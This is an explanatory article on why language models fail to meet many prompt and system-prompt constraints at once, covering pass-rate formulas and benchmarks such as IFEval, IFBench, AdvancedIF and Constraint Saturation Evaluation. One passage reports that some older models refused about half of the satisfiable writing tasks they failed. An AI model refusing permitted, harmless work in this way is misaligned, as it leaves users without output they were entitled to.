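# Following many constraints and system prompts at once: why language models fail and how context-aware reward models might help

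## What a prompt with several constraints asks for, and how compliance is scored

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce a response that meets the requirements in its prompt. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, starting from the text of the prompt. People usually want more than content from a response, such as a summary of at most a hundred words, an email in a polite tone, or an answer that never names a competitor. Each of these checkable requirements is called a constraint. By 2026, the better models usually meet a familiar constraint, such as a word limit, when it is the only one. They do noticeably worse when a response must meet six or ten constraints at once, or when the constraints are standing rules at the top of a long conversation.

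Constraints can come from the user prompt, the system prompt, or earlier messages in the conversation. The user prompt is what the person using the model types. The system prompt is text placed before the conversation, usually by the product's developer, that sets rules for every reply. Most users never see it. A constraint given in an earlier message can also apply for the rest of the conversation.

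### A library assistant with four rules

A public library's website might have a chat assistant whose system prompt sets four constraints: every reply must stay under 80 words, contain no bulleted list, use language suited to a ten-year-old, and end with one question. A visitor asks for the steps to renew a library card. The list rule is slightly awkward to follow here, since steps are usually written as a list.

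Response A is a thorough 140-word bulleted list in adult language, with a closing question. Response B is 70 words of simple prose:

> To keep using your library card, you need to renew it once a year. First, find your card and look at the date on the front. Next, bring the card to the help desk with a grown-up. Then tell the librarian your address, so that we know where you live. The librarian will type it in and hand your card back. Would you like to know when we open today?

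Response C is Response B without its last sentence. All three responses correctly explain how to renew the card, so they differ only in how well they follow the library's rules.

| Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 words | no | yes | yes |
| No bulleted list | no | yes | yes |
| Language for a ten-year-old | no | yes | yes |
| One closing question | yes | yes | no |
| Constraints met | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
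| Every constraint met | no | yes | no |

### Two pass rates

Researchers summarise results like these in two ways. Let $N$ be the number of tasks and $k_i$ the number of constraints in task $i$. Let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to task $i$ satisfies its $j$-th constraint, and 0 if it does not. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all individual constraints that the responses satisfy:

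$$\text{constraint-level pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i}$$

The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks in which the response satisfies every constraint:

$$\text{task-level pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} v_{ij}$$

The second rate is strict because it uses the product of the constraint scores, so a single zero makes the score for the whole task zero. Both names follow *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026); earlier papers use other names for the same quantities.

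Response A has a constraint-level rate of 1/4, or 25%, and a task-level score of 0. For Response B the figures are 100% and 1, and for Response C they are 75% and 0. If we count the three responses as three tasks, the constraint-level pass rate is (1 + 4 + 3)/12, or about 67%, which is twice the task-level pass rate of (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 33%.

Which rate is better depends on the purpose. If the library needs the closing question, C should count as a failure, as it does in the task-level rate. But that rate also counts C, which breaks one rule, the same as A, which breaks three. The constraint-level rate preserves the difference, and someone trying to fix the assistant will want its breakdown by constraint.

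Easy items inflate the constraint-level rate. If the library's list also checked whether the response explains how to renew the card at all, all three responses would pass that item, and the constraint-level rate would rise from 67% to 73% (11 of 15) without any change to the responses. The task-level rate would stay at 33%. Several benchmarks include items of this kind. Task-level rates depend heavily on how many constraints each task has. A score of 75% on prompts with two constraints is not comparable to 75% on prompts with ten, yet published scores often omit the number of constraints.

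### What a program can check, and what needs a rubric

Both formulas take the values $v_{ij}$ as given, so someone or something has to supply them. One source is a verifier, a program that decides whether a response satisfies a constraint. A verifier can check three of the library's four rules by counting the words, looking for lines that start with a bullet character, and testing whether the text ends in a question mark and contains no others. The programmer still has to decide details the library left open, such as whether "grown-up" is one word or two and whether a numbered list counts as a bulleted one.

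Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, ran into the same problem with an instruction to end an email with a fixed phrase. A model that puts the phrase in bold has followed the instruction, but the asterisks that mark bold text make a plain text match fail. They therefore report two versions of every score. The strict version checks the response as it stands. The loose version also checks copies with the bold and italic markers, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") or the last line removed, in every combination, which makes eight variants including the original. The response passes if any variant passes. The loose version accepts the bold phrase, but it also passes some responses that break an instruction. For example, an 84-word reply from the library assistant whose first line is a six-word greeting would pass the loose check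 at 78 words.

A short program can't determine whether a ten-year-old could follow a text. Readability formulas estimate a school grade from the length of words and sentences, so they can miss hard words that are short, such as "levy" and "lien". Zhou and colleagues left out constraints whose standard people disagree about, such as a request for a funny tone. To score such constraints anyway, researchers write a rubric, a list of yes/no questions in plain language for judging a response to one prompt. A judge model, a language model or reward model that assesses responses, then answers each question. A rubric for the library prompt might include "Would a ten-year-old understand every sentence?" alongside the three questions that a program could answer.

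Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, tested how well a judge model checks constraints with and without the help of programs. They sampled 200 instructions, collected responses from five models, and compared the verdicts of GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) with those of human annotators. On questions that a rule could decide, such as length and keywords, GPT-4 alone agreed with the humans 82.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.4% when GPT-4 only picked out the relevant part of the response and a program made the decision. On open-ended questions, where no program applied, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 86.3% of the time. Judge models have improved since then and probably count better, but a program still gives the same verdict on every run and takes very little compute.

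People do not always agree with one another, so an agreement rate in the eighties is better than it sounds. In *FollowBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked three experts whether responses in 100 cases satisfied all their constraints. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. A GPT-4 judge agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time when its prompt showed how the instruction had been built up, one constraint at a time. Agreement fell to 79% without that history, and to 67% with a standard prompt that asked for an overall quality score from 0 to 10 and counted anything above 5 as a pass. How the judge model is prompted seems to matter about as much as which model it is, and a general quality score is a poor substitute for checking each constraint separately.

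The same judgments can train a model as well as grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to one prompt (16 in the experiments in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). A scorer gives each response a number, the reward. The training algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards slightly more probable and the others less probable, and these changes add up over thousands of prompts. The scorer can be a verifier, but for open-ended requests developers have more often used a reward model, which they typically train on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Suppose a reward model gives thorough answers higher scores, with 0.9 for A and 0.6 each for B and C (the numbers are invented). The average is 0.7, so training makes long bulleted lists more likely,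 even though the library ruled them out. B and C tie, so nothing in this batch pushes the policy towards the closing question. Training uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so a constraint that the scorer overlooks has no effect on the policy.

### IFEval and its first successors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2023, became the most popular one for instruction following. They used only constraints that a simple program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive and a judge model's errors become errors in the scores. The 25 types of constraint include forbidden words, a required number of paragraphs, all-lowercase text, valid JSON and the absence of commas. They added one to three of these to simple requests, removed combinations that made no sense, had a model rephrase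 the prompts for variety, and edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

GPT-4 reached a constraint-level pass rate of 83.6% and a task-level rate of 76.9% on the strict checks in 2023. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, reached 55.8% and 43.1%. The gap between the two rates was about 7 points for GPT-4 and 13 for PaLM 2 S, on prompts with no more than three constraints.

Scores have risen since then. Xu and colleagues describe frontier models as near perfect on IFEval. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 64 models, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 95.0%. Pyatkin and colleagues note that some models with as few as two billion parameters score above 80%. An IFEval score reported without its type is ambiguous, since it can be any of four rates (constraint-level or task-level, strict or loose). Whichever rate is used, the benchmark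 no longer separates good models from very good ones.

FollowBench added a controlled way to raise the difficulty. Jiang and colleagues started from a plain request and added one constraint at a time, up to five, giving five versions of each request. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for Chinese films, then for Chinese films from before 1990. The set has 820 instructions. Programs check the answers to closed questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers to open ones. The "hard satisfaction rate" is the task-level pass rate, and the "soft satisfaction rate" is the constraint-level one. With one constraint the two are identical by definition, and GPT-4 scored 84.7%. With five constraints its task-level rate was 61.9% and its constraint-level rate 72.3%. This design isolates the effect of the number of constraints better than comparing unrelated prompts would. It still differs considerably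 from the library's situation, because only one FollowBench category mixes different kinds of constraints. In the others, the added constraints are all of one kind, such as style or format.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, turned the splitting of an instruction into the scoring method itself. Experts broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. In one example the instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each with a numbered customer label, and then a two-sentence summary. It yields eight questions. Graders apply them strictly, so a single review that runs to two sentences earns a "no". The harder half of the set averages 6.3 questions per instruction, against 2.7 in the easier half. The score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio or DRFR, is

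$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 for a "yes" and $m_i$ is the number of questions for instruction $i$. This is the constraint-level pass rate in other letters. Qin and colleagues had three experts grade the same responses both by these questions and by a general score from 1 to 5, and the experts agreed with one another more often on the questions, especially for the harder instructions. That result is much of the reason why later benchmarks use rubrics. The drawback is that the headline number does not reveal how many instructions a model followed completely.

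ComplexBench, by Wen and colleagues, focuses on how constraints combine. In the library prompt, all four constraints must hold at once, a structure Wen and colleagues call "And". A "Chain" sets several tasks in sequence, each with its own constraints. A "Selection" makes the constraints depend on a condition, as in "describe this painting in English if it shows an animal, and in Chinese otherwise". These structures can be nested. In a sample of 300 professional instructions from a commercial chat service, Wen and colleagues found selections and nested structures that existing benchmarks had hardly covered, while everyday requests were simpler.

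The structure also changes the scoring. If a model chooses the wrong branch of a selection, the constraints in the right branch no longer mean much, so ComplexBench marks every question that depends on a failed one as failed too. If $r_q$ is the verdict on question $q$ and $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions it depends on, the corrected verdict is

$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

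which is 1 only when the question and everything it rests on are 1. The final score is DRFR with these corrected verdicts. Across 1,150 instructions and 5,306 questions GPT-4 scored 80.0%. It reached 88.1% on And, and 67.5% where chains and selections occurred together.

The overall figure means that GPT-4 failed a fifth of the questions, though Wen and colleagues read it as a fifth of the complex instructions. The two pass rates are easy to confuse in this way. Instructions have more than four questions each on average, so the share with at least one failure is almost certainly larger than a fifth. A further test gives some idea of how much larger. Wen and colleagues grouped instructions that were identical except for the condition, so that each version called for a different branch, and counted a group as passed only if the model got everything right in every version. For nested selections,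 GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups. Some of its successes on single versions must have come from habitually choosing a branch that happened to fit.

### IFBench and the problem of practised constraints

Models may score high on IFEval because they have become good at following precise constraints in general, or because developers trained them on IFEval's 25 constraint types. There is direct evidence for the second explanation. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that many technical reports describe special training data for following precise constraints, and that Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B describes building such data from IFEval's own list.

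In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench, which replaces the list with 58 new constraints. Some were suggested by people who use language models, and others were written to test basic skills such as counting, copying and formatting. One requires two declarative sentences for every question. Programs check compliance with all of them. Pyatkin and colleagues added the constraints to real user requests that had never been public, had people confirm that each pairing made sense, and kept 300 prompts with at most two constraints each. In the part of the benchmark that spans several messages, the model receives a request and an existing answer, then has to rewrite the answer to satisfy a constraint.

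Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, shows the same pattern, with 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraints instead of the general skill. Overfitting probably explains much of the drop, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints. A ratio of sentence types is harder to keep than a ban on commas, with or without practice. The drop therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and the two scores alone cannot show how much each contributes.

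IFBench has since become a standard test, and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis includes it in the suite it runs on new models. Its constraints are still hard to satisfy together. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of conversations built from one to three IFBench constraints.

Verifiers of this kind, including those in IFEval and IFBench, check whether a response meets the constraints but not whether it does the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A model can satisfy that rule with a string of words that isn't a usable recipe, and the program will pass it. InFoBench and ComplexBench avoid this by making the basic task one of their questions, but this requires a judge.

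### AdvancedIF

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the first benchmark here that tests system prompts, and it comes closest to the library's situation. Human experts wrote its 1,645 prompts and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. In 402 of the prompts, a single user message contains at least six instructions. Another 736 are conversations in which the final reply has to respect things the user said earlier. The remaining 507 test whether the model follows a system prompt with rules on length, format, tone, language or safety. These are the longest and have the most criteria, with averages of 11.2 turns and 9.8 criteria.

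One rubric in the paper, from a related set of training data, shows how specific the criteria are. The user wants hiking suggestions for the Ozarks. The rubric's seven questions include whether there are five to eight hikes, whether they are ordered from shortest to longest time, whether each time has the form "Xhrs Xmins", and whether the headers are bold, italic and underlined. A model's response met every criterion except the last, because its headers were only bold, so its constraint-level rate is 86%. AdvancedIF reports only the task-level rate, under which that response would score zero. Response B would pass under the same rule, and A and C would fail.

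He et al. tested models from 2025, with reasoning turned on where available. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each group for which each model met every criterion.

| Model | Single complex message | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
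| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

Even GPT-5 broke at least one criterion in more than a quarter of the system-prompt conversations. He and colleagues scored Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, on both IFEval and AdvancedIF. It averaged 89.9% on IFEval, but 51.4% on AdvancedIF and 42.4% on the system-prompt group.

These figures understate how well models do in ordinary use, because the annotators tested their prompts on a model as they wrote them and kept only those it failed. It is also hard to tell how much of the low system-prompt score is due to the system prompts themselves, because those conversations are longer and have more criteria to meet, and either would lower a task-level rate. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on system prompts than on instructions from earlier turns.

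The judge adds some noise. He and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, whose agreement with a separate set of human verdicts was 0.723 as measured by F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. With six to ten criteria per prompt, one mistaken "no" is enough to fail a response that deserved to pass. A mistaken "yes" does less damage because it changes the result only when it hides the sole violation. The three-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may therefore mean little, but the fifteen-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 is harder to attribute to judging errors.

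All five models in the table have successors, but few public scores are available for the newer models. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed only two models on its AdvancedIF leaderboard, compared with 64 for IFEval, which no longer distinguished between models.

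## Why the chance of meeting every constraint falls as constraints are added

The AdvancedIF scores leave open how much of a low task-level pass rate comes simply from the number of criteria. Some of it must, for a reason that needs no experiment. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, and meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The chance of meeting all $k$ of them is then

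$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

At 90% per constraint, a model meets eight constraints together only 43% of the time.

| Rate per constraint | All of 2 | All of 4 | All of 8 | All of 12 | Count at which joint success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 69 |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 54% | 14 |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 28% | 7 |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% | 7% | 4 |

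Small differences in reliability therefore matter a lot on long lists. A model that misses one constraint in a hundred can be given up to 68 constraints and still meet them all more than half the time, but the limit is six for a model that misses one in ten.

When constraints differ in difficulty, $p^k$ becomes the product of their separate success rates, so the result depends on which constraints a prompt contains as well as how many. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on single instructions: 95% for avoiding a keyword, 88% for bullet points, 87% for a paragraph count and 73% for a sentence count. The product of these four rates is 53%. For four easier instructions from the same list (include a keyword, add a title, use quotation marks, avoid commas), it is 98%.

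Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, objects that in most work on the subject, the mix of instructions and the difficulty of the task change along with the number of instructions. But when the constraints all come from one pool, their number predicts performance fairly well. According to Kutomanov, *When Instructions Multiply* tested up to ten instructions at once, and a regression that used only their number predicted the share of fully correct answers with an error of about 10%.

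The formula assumes that each constraint is as easy to meet alongside others as it is alone, and that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another. Either assumption could be wrong, and testing them requires an experiment that varies the number of constraints while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the most detailed such experiment, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), which tested 15 models. CSE has 36 types of constraint. Some ban a letter or require certain words, for example. Others set an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs, fix the order of the sentences, or require some arithmetic in the text. One requires each sentence to start with the last word of the sentence before it. Each task gives a topic and 1 to 12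 constraints. A task with four constraints might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

Programs made all 369,753 checks, with some errors that come up below.

Random combinations of such constraints often contradict each other. Sentences can't grow steadily longer and also alternate between short and long, and 50 words won't fill six sentences of at least ten words each. A filter rejects combinations like these before they reach any model. It removes about 32% of the random draws at four constraints and about 98% at twelve, so the remaining twelve-constraint tasks contain fewer of the constraints that clash with many others. Vasileva kept the numerical targets in the same ranges at every count, for example 40 to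 60 words. She also rated each constraint's difficulty by how often models met it alone, and found no significant difference in average difficulty between counts. So the decline probably isn't due to longer lists having harder constraints. However, the filter only removes contradictions that its rules cover, and some of the remaining combinations may be extremely awkward to write for.

She also added 444 deliberately impossible tasks, which account for 55,645 of the checks. No model passed any of these tasks. When a prompt banned a letter and required a word containing it, models nearly always included the word, which broke the ban. The main results are based on the other 314,108 checks.

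Across the 15 models, the constraint-level pass rate declines gently. Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for one to eight constraints:

$$\text{constraint-level rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint leaves the average rate at about 92% of its previous value. The curve then predicted the results for nine to twelve constraints, which she had held back from the fit, to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The task-level rate falls much faster:

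$$\text{task-level rate}(k) = e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

Here each added constraint reduces the value to about 69% of what it was, apart from the small constant. The table compares the two fitted curves with the values the first would imply if $p^k$ held for the pooled data.

| Constraints | Constraint-level rate | Task-level rate | Constraint-level rate to the power $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
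| 2 | 66.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 5.2% | 0.08% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 1.4% | under 0.001% |

The measured task-level rate at eight constraints was 5.7%, slightly above the fitted value.

Models vary widely around these averages. GPT-5.5 first passes fewer than half of the tasks at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus at six and Gemini 3.1 Pro at four. The other twelve models fall below half at three or fewer, and Kimi K2.6 does so with a single constraint. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but that describes only the best two models, and only if passing half the tasks counts as reliable.

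The limit also depends on these particular constraints. Vasileva adjusted each one in pilot tests on three models, aiming for models to meet it 20% to 80% of the time when it was the only constraint. Several ended up much easier than that, but many are puzzles that few customers would set, such as making sentence lengths form a palindrome. A system prompt with six ordinary rules about tone, length and format should be much easier to follow than six constraints drawn from this pool.

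### Whether the failures are independent

Vasileva attributes the collapse to the accumulation of constraints, not to conflicts between pairs of them. On her account, each constraint fails more or less independently, so a model that is only moderately reliable on each one will rarely meet them all. The last column of the table seems to refute this. If models met each of eight constraints independently at the pooled rate of 41%, they would pass under 0.1% of the tasks. They passed 5.7%, more than fifty times as many.

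Most of that discrepancy comes from averaging before multiplying. If one model meets each constraint 70% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, their average is 40%, and $0.4^8$ is 0.07%. But the better model passes $0.7^8$, or 5.8%, of the eight-constraint tasks and the worse one almost none, so the true average is 2.9%. The pooled calculation is too low by a factor of more than forty, even though failures within each model are independent in this example.

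At eight constraints, the models in Vasileva's results meet individual constraints at rates ranging from 80.2% for GPT-5.5 to 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Applying the same calculation to each model, by raising its rate to the eighth power, and then averaging the results gives 1.5%, about twenty times the pooled figure. GPT-5.5 contributes three quarters of that average. The 5.7% therefore doesn't show how a typical model performs with eight constraints, and the paper's description of "a model" that passes individual constraints at 41% doesn't refer to any particular model.

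Differences between tasks can explain the remaining increase from 1.5% to 5.7%. If one model meets each constraint 70% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, the arithmetic is the same as in the two-model example. Whole tasks must differ in difficulty for this to work, because scattering easy and hard constraints at random through every task would not raise joint success above $p^k$. Tasks in CSE could differ in this way for several reasons. The filter favours some combinations over others, some topics may suit the constraints better, and a model may run out of room for its answer or refuse a task outright, which fails nearly every constraint at once.

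The number of constraints at which each model's task-level rate drops below 50% gives a rough check of the formula $p^k$. For twelve of the 15 models, the formula predicts this number exactly when $p$ is the model's own constraint-level rate. This is weak support, because those models drop below 50% so early that a wrong prediction was unlikely. The three best models drop below 50% later than the formula predicts. Claude 4.7 Opus has a constraint-level rate of 80.2% at five constraints, which implies a task-level rate of 33%, yet it passed at least half of those tasks. The formula predicts that it would drop below 50% at four constraints, but it did so at six. GPT-5.5 did so at seven instead of the predicted six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at four instead of three. So in the strongest models, successes and failures cluster noticeably within responses.

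Vasileva's main evidence for independence is a direct measurement. For 601 pairs of constraints, she calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes/no outcomes. It is 0 when the failure of one constraint carries no information about the other, and 1 when they always pass or fail together. If two constraints have pass rates $p$ and $q$, the chance of meeting both is

$$P(\text{both met}) = pq + \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

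She calculated phi separately for each model and held the number of constraints fixed, so that differences between models and the general decline could not inflate it. She then took the median across models for each pair. The mean over all pairs was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The strongest correlations have simple explanations. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic that needs a fixed number of sentences have a phi of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences violates both.

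A correlation of 0.067 has a negligible effect on a single pair of constraints. If each has a pass rate of 80%, it raises the chance of meeting both from 64% to 65.1%. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, and the effects add up. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which every pair has the same correlation, 0.067 would raise GPT-5.5's expected task-level rate at eight constraints from 17% to about 24%, and the average over all 15 models from 1.5% to about 2.7%. The remaining gap to 5.7% is probably due to dependence that 0.067 understates, since a median across models does not reflect the few in which failures cluster strongly.

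The phi measurement counts against the popular explanation that particular pairs of constraints compete and that a prompt writer could avoid the bad pairings, since only one pair had a correlation below −0.05. But phi can't detect an effect that weakens all constraints about equally, so it doesn't show that constraints have no effect on each other. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints given alone. At that rate, it would have passed 89% of the tasks with seven constraints, but it passed fewer than half because its rate per constraint fell to 83.8%. Most of its loss therefore comes from meeting each constraint less reliably when others are present, and only a minor part comes from multiplying small, fixed failure rates. The cause of this drop in reliability is still unknown.

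Vasileva also reports that models beat the independence prediction by 26 points with one constraint and by about one point with twelve. She calls the difference synergy, but ends up describing it as a base-rate artifact. A single constraint has nothing to combine with, so the 26 points must come from the prediction itself. It apparently uses pass rates averaged over all constraint counts, which are far too low for a single constraint.

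Constraints are not nearly independent on every benchmark. On FollowBench's five-constraint prompts, GPT-4 met 72.3% of individual constraints. If the constraints were independent, it would have met all five on about 20% of prompts, but it did so on 61.9%. Models tend to meet or miss related requirements together, so adding a fifth rule about format probably reduces the chance of meeting every constraint less than adding a first rule about sentence order.

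### Missing tags, short budgets and refusals

Some models' scores on CSE partly reflect how the test extracts answers. Models are supposed to put the final answer between a pair of tags, and a script scores only the text inside them. When the tags are missing, the script scores the entire response, including any reasoning before the answer. That reasoning usually breaks most of the constraints. Twelve models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 73% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%.

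Missing tags make whole responses fail, which distorts comparisons between the two pass rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eleventh by constraint-level rate (42.1%) but third by task-level rate (39.4%). Vasileva attributes this difference in rank to the tags, because Gemini's answers with no missing tags tend to meet every constraint and its other answers tend to meet few. Missing tags probably also explain why Gemini exceeded $p^k$ in the previous section. DeepSeek's two rates are identical at 22.4%, partly because of missing tags and partly because the rates weight tasks differently. The overall constraint-level rate counts a twelve-constraint task twelve times, while the task-level rate counts it once, so the constraint-level rate gives more weight to the hardest tasks.

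The output limit also affects scores. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and long reasoning can use these up before the answer is complete. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude 4.7 Opus to 16,384, the model moved from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro first dropped below 50% at three constraints with the standard limit, and at five in a later experiment with a higher limit. Claude 4.7 Opus's constraint-level rate rises from 78.9% at one constraint to 84.8% at three, which is hard to explain if adding constraints only makes the task harder. Its scores also exclude 340 tasks that Anthropic's safety filter blocked.

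Refusals lower the scores of OpenAI's older models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined about half of the satisfiable tasks they failed, whereas the Llama models and Grok 4.1 declined fewer than 1%. A refusal is a failure for the person who wanted the text, but it is little evidence of how many constraints the model could have met if it had tried.

Vasileva also audited the checking programs, using Claude Opus 4.6 to review samples of near misses and then confirming the errors by hand. One program misread so many answers to logic puzzles that DeepSeek's pass rate on them would have risen from 15% to 59% if the answers had been read correctly. She fixed this and two other faults and rescored everything. A fourth fault remains. In about 27% of the sampled failures on an ordering puzzle, the model had the right order but in a format the program could not read.

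These problems don't fully explain the decline, which also appears in models with nearly perfect tag use and no refusals. But they make the exact number of constraints at which DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemini or the older GPT models drop below 50% fairly meaningless. GPT-5.5's figure of seven is more reliable, although refusals also account for some of its failures.

### Which constraints fail first

Adding constraints lowers the pass rate much more for some constraints than for others. Models met an exact sentence count essentially every time when it was the only constraint, but 54% of the time over all tasks. For the rule that each sentence must begin with the last word of the one before, the pass rate was 86% alone and 30% over all tasks. For a rule forbidding a word, it fell only from 98% to 90%. Vasileva measured the share of the original pass rate that each group of constraints lost with each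 added constraint. Structural constraints, such as word, sentence and paragraph counts, lost about twice as much as lexical ones, which concern particular words and letters (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.9 to 2.3).

She offers a more general account based on partial credit. Each checking program also returns a score between 0 and 1 for how close the response came to complying. A text of 48 words scores about 0.96 against a target of 50, even though it fails. The gap between this score and the pass rate is large when models often come close but miss. Models averaged 78.6% partial credit for using no word twice, but fully met the constraint only 28.4% of the time. For required words the gap was two points, since a word is either there or not. Compliance tended to fall faster for constraints with larger gaps (the rank correlation between the gap and the slope of the decline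 was −0.58).

Vasileva calls this the comprehension-maintenance gap, meaning that the model understands the constraint but does not sustain it to the end of the text. That is plausible for counting and for avoiding repetition, where a single slip anywhere breaks the constraint. But the partial score is a doubtful measure of understanding, because a text written without knowledge of a ban on the letter "k" would still consist overwhelmingly of other letters. The letter ban also fits the theory poorly. Its gap of 49 points is among the largest, yet it kept 95% of its pass rate at eight or more constraints. In genuine failures, 70.6% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response. Models therefore seem to break the ban almost at once or not at all, which does not seem to fit a gradual failure over a long text.

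Some of these findings also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier abstract, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Vasileva reported on 30 constraints and 14 models. Relational constraints degraded fastest, at 2.4 times the rate of lexical ones, and the order in which groups failed was unrelated to how hard they were on their own. In the larger version, a group's difficulty on its own predicts that order fairly well. The mean correlation between failures rose from 0.017 to 0.067, and the reported performance floor of about 16% no longer appeared in the average curve. Both versions show the steep fall in joint success and the figure of five to six constraints. The ranking of constraint groups seems to depend on which constraints are in the pool.

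### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tested whether planning before writing helps, as it might if the failures came from disorganised writing. Three models were run with a plan and, with an equal output budget, without one. The constraint-level curves were practically the same, at $93.0\% \times 0.948^{k-1}$ without the plan and $90.2\% \times 0.952^{k-1}$ with it. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, dropped below 50% with slightly fewer constraints when it planned. Two of the models followed the planning instruction every time and the third 56% of the time, so failure to plan explains little of the null result. All of the models may already have done some planning without being told to, in which case the test shows only that a prescribed plan adds nothing.

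Self-correction, in which the model was given its own response and told to check and revise it, did somewhat better. It raised the task-level rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for Claude 4.7 Opus. The weakest of the three gained the most, presumably because more of its responses contained an error it could find and fix.

In the last test, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote five responses to a task, which counted as passed if any of the five met every constraint. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts would be

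$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If attempts were independent and $p$ were 20%, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted gains were 51 to 54 points at the best count for each model, but the actual gains were 22 to 24. The five responses almost always differed in wording, but they tended to fail on the same tasks. This fits the conclusion above about whole tasks, that a model can do some and not others, and repeated attempts help only with those in between.

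Retries and correction moved the 50% point by one or two constraints. The retry figure also overstates the practical benefit, because a checking program picked out the successful response. When no program can check the constraints, someone who sends one of five answers to a customer needs another way to tell which one is right.

The remaining option is to make the model more reliable on each constraint. A small relative improvement in $p$ produces roughly $k$ times that improvement in $p^k$. With eight constraints, going from 90% to 95% per constraint raises joint success from 43% to 66%, and going on to 99% raises it to 92%.

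### Hundreds and thousands of keywords

A limit of six or seven constraints seems to conflict with a better-known result. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions at a time, and the best handled more than a hundred almost perfectly. Every instruction was to include a given word in a business report. The words came from US company filings, and a program checked for exact matches.

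When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Accuracy fell in three patterns as the list grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering, stayed nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply while the list was still short and levelled off at 7% to 15%. With longer lists, models increasingly left words out instead of writing a near variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

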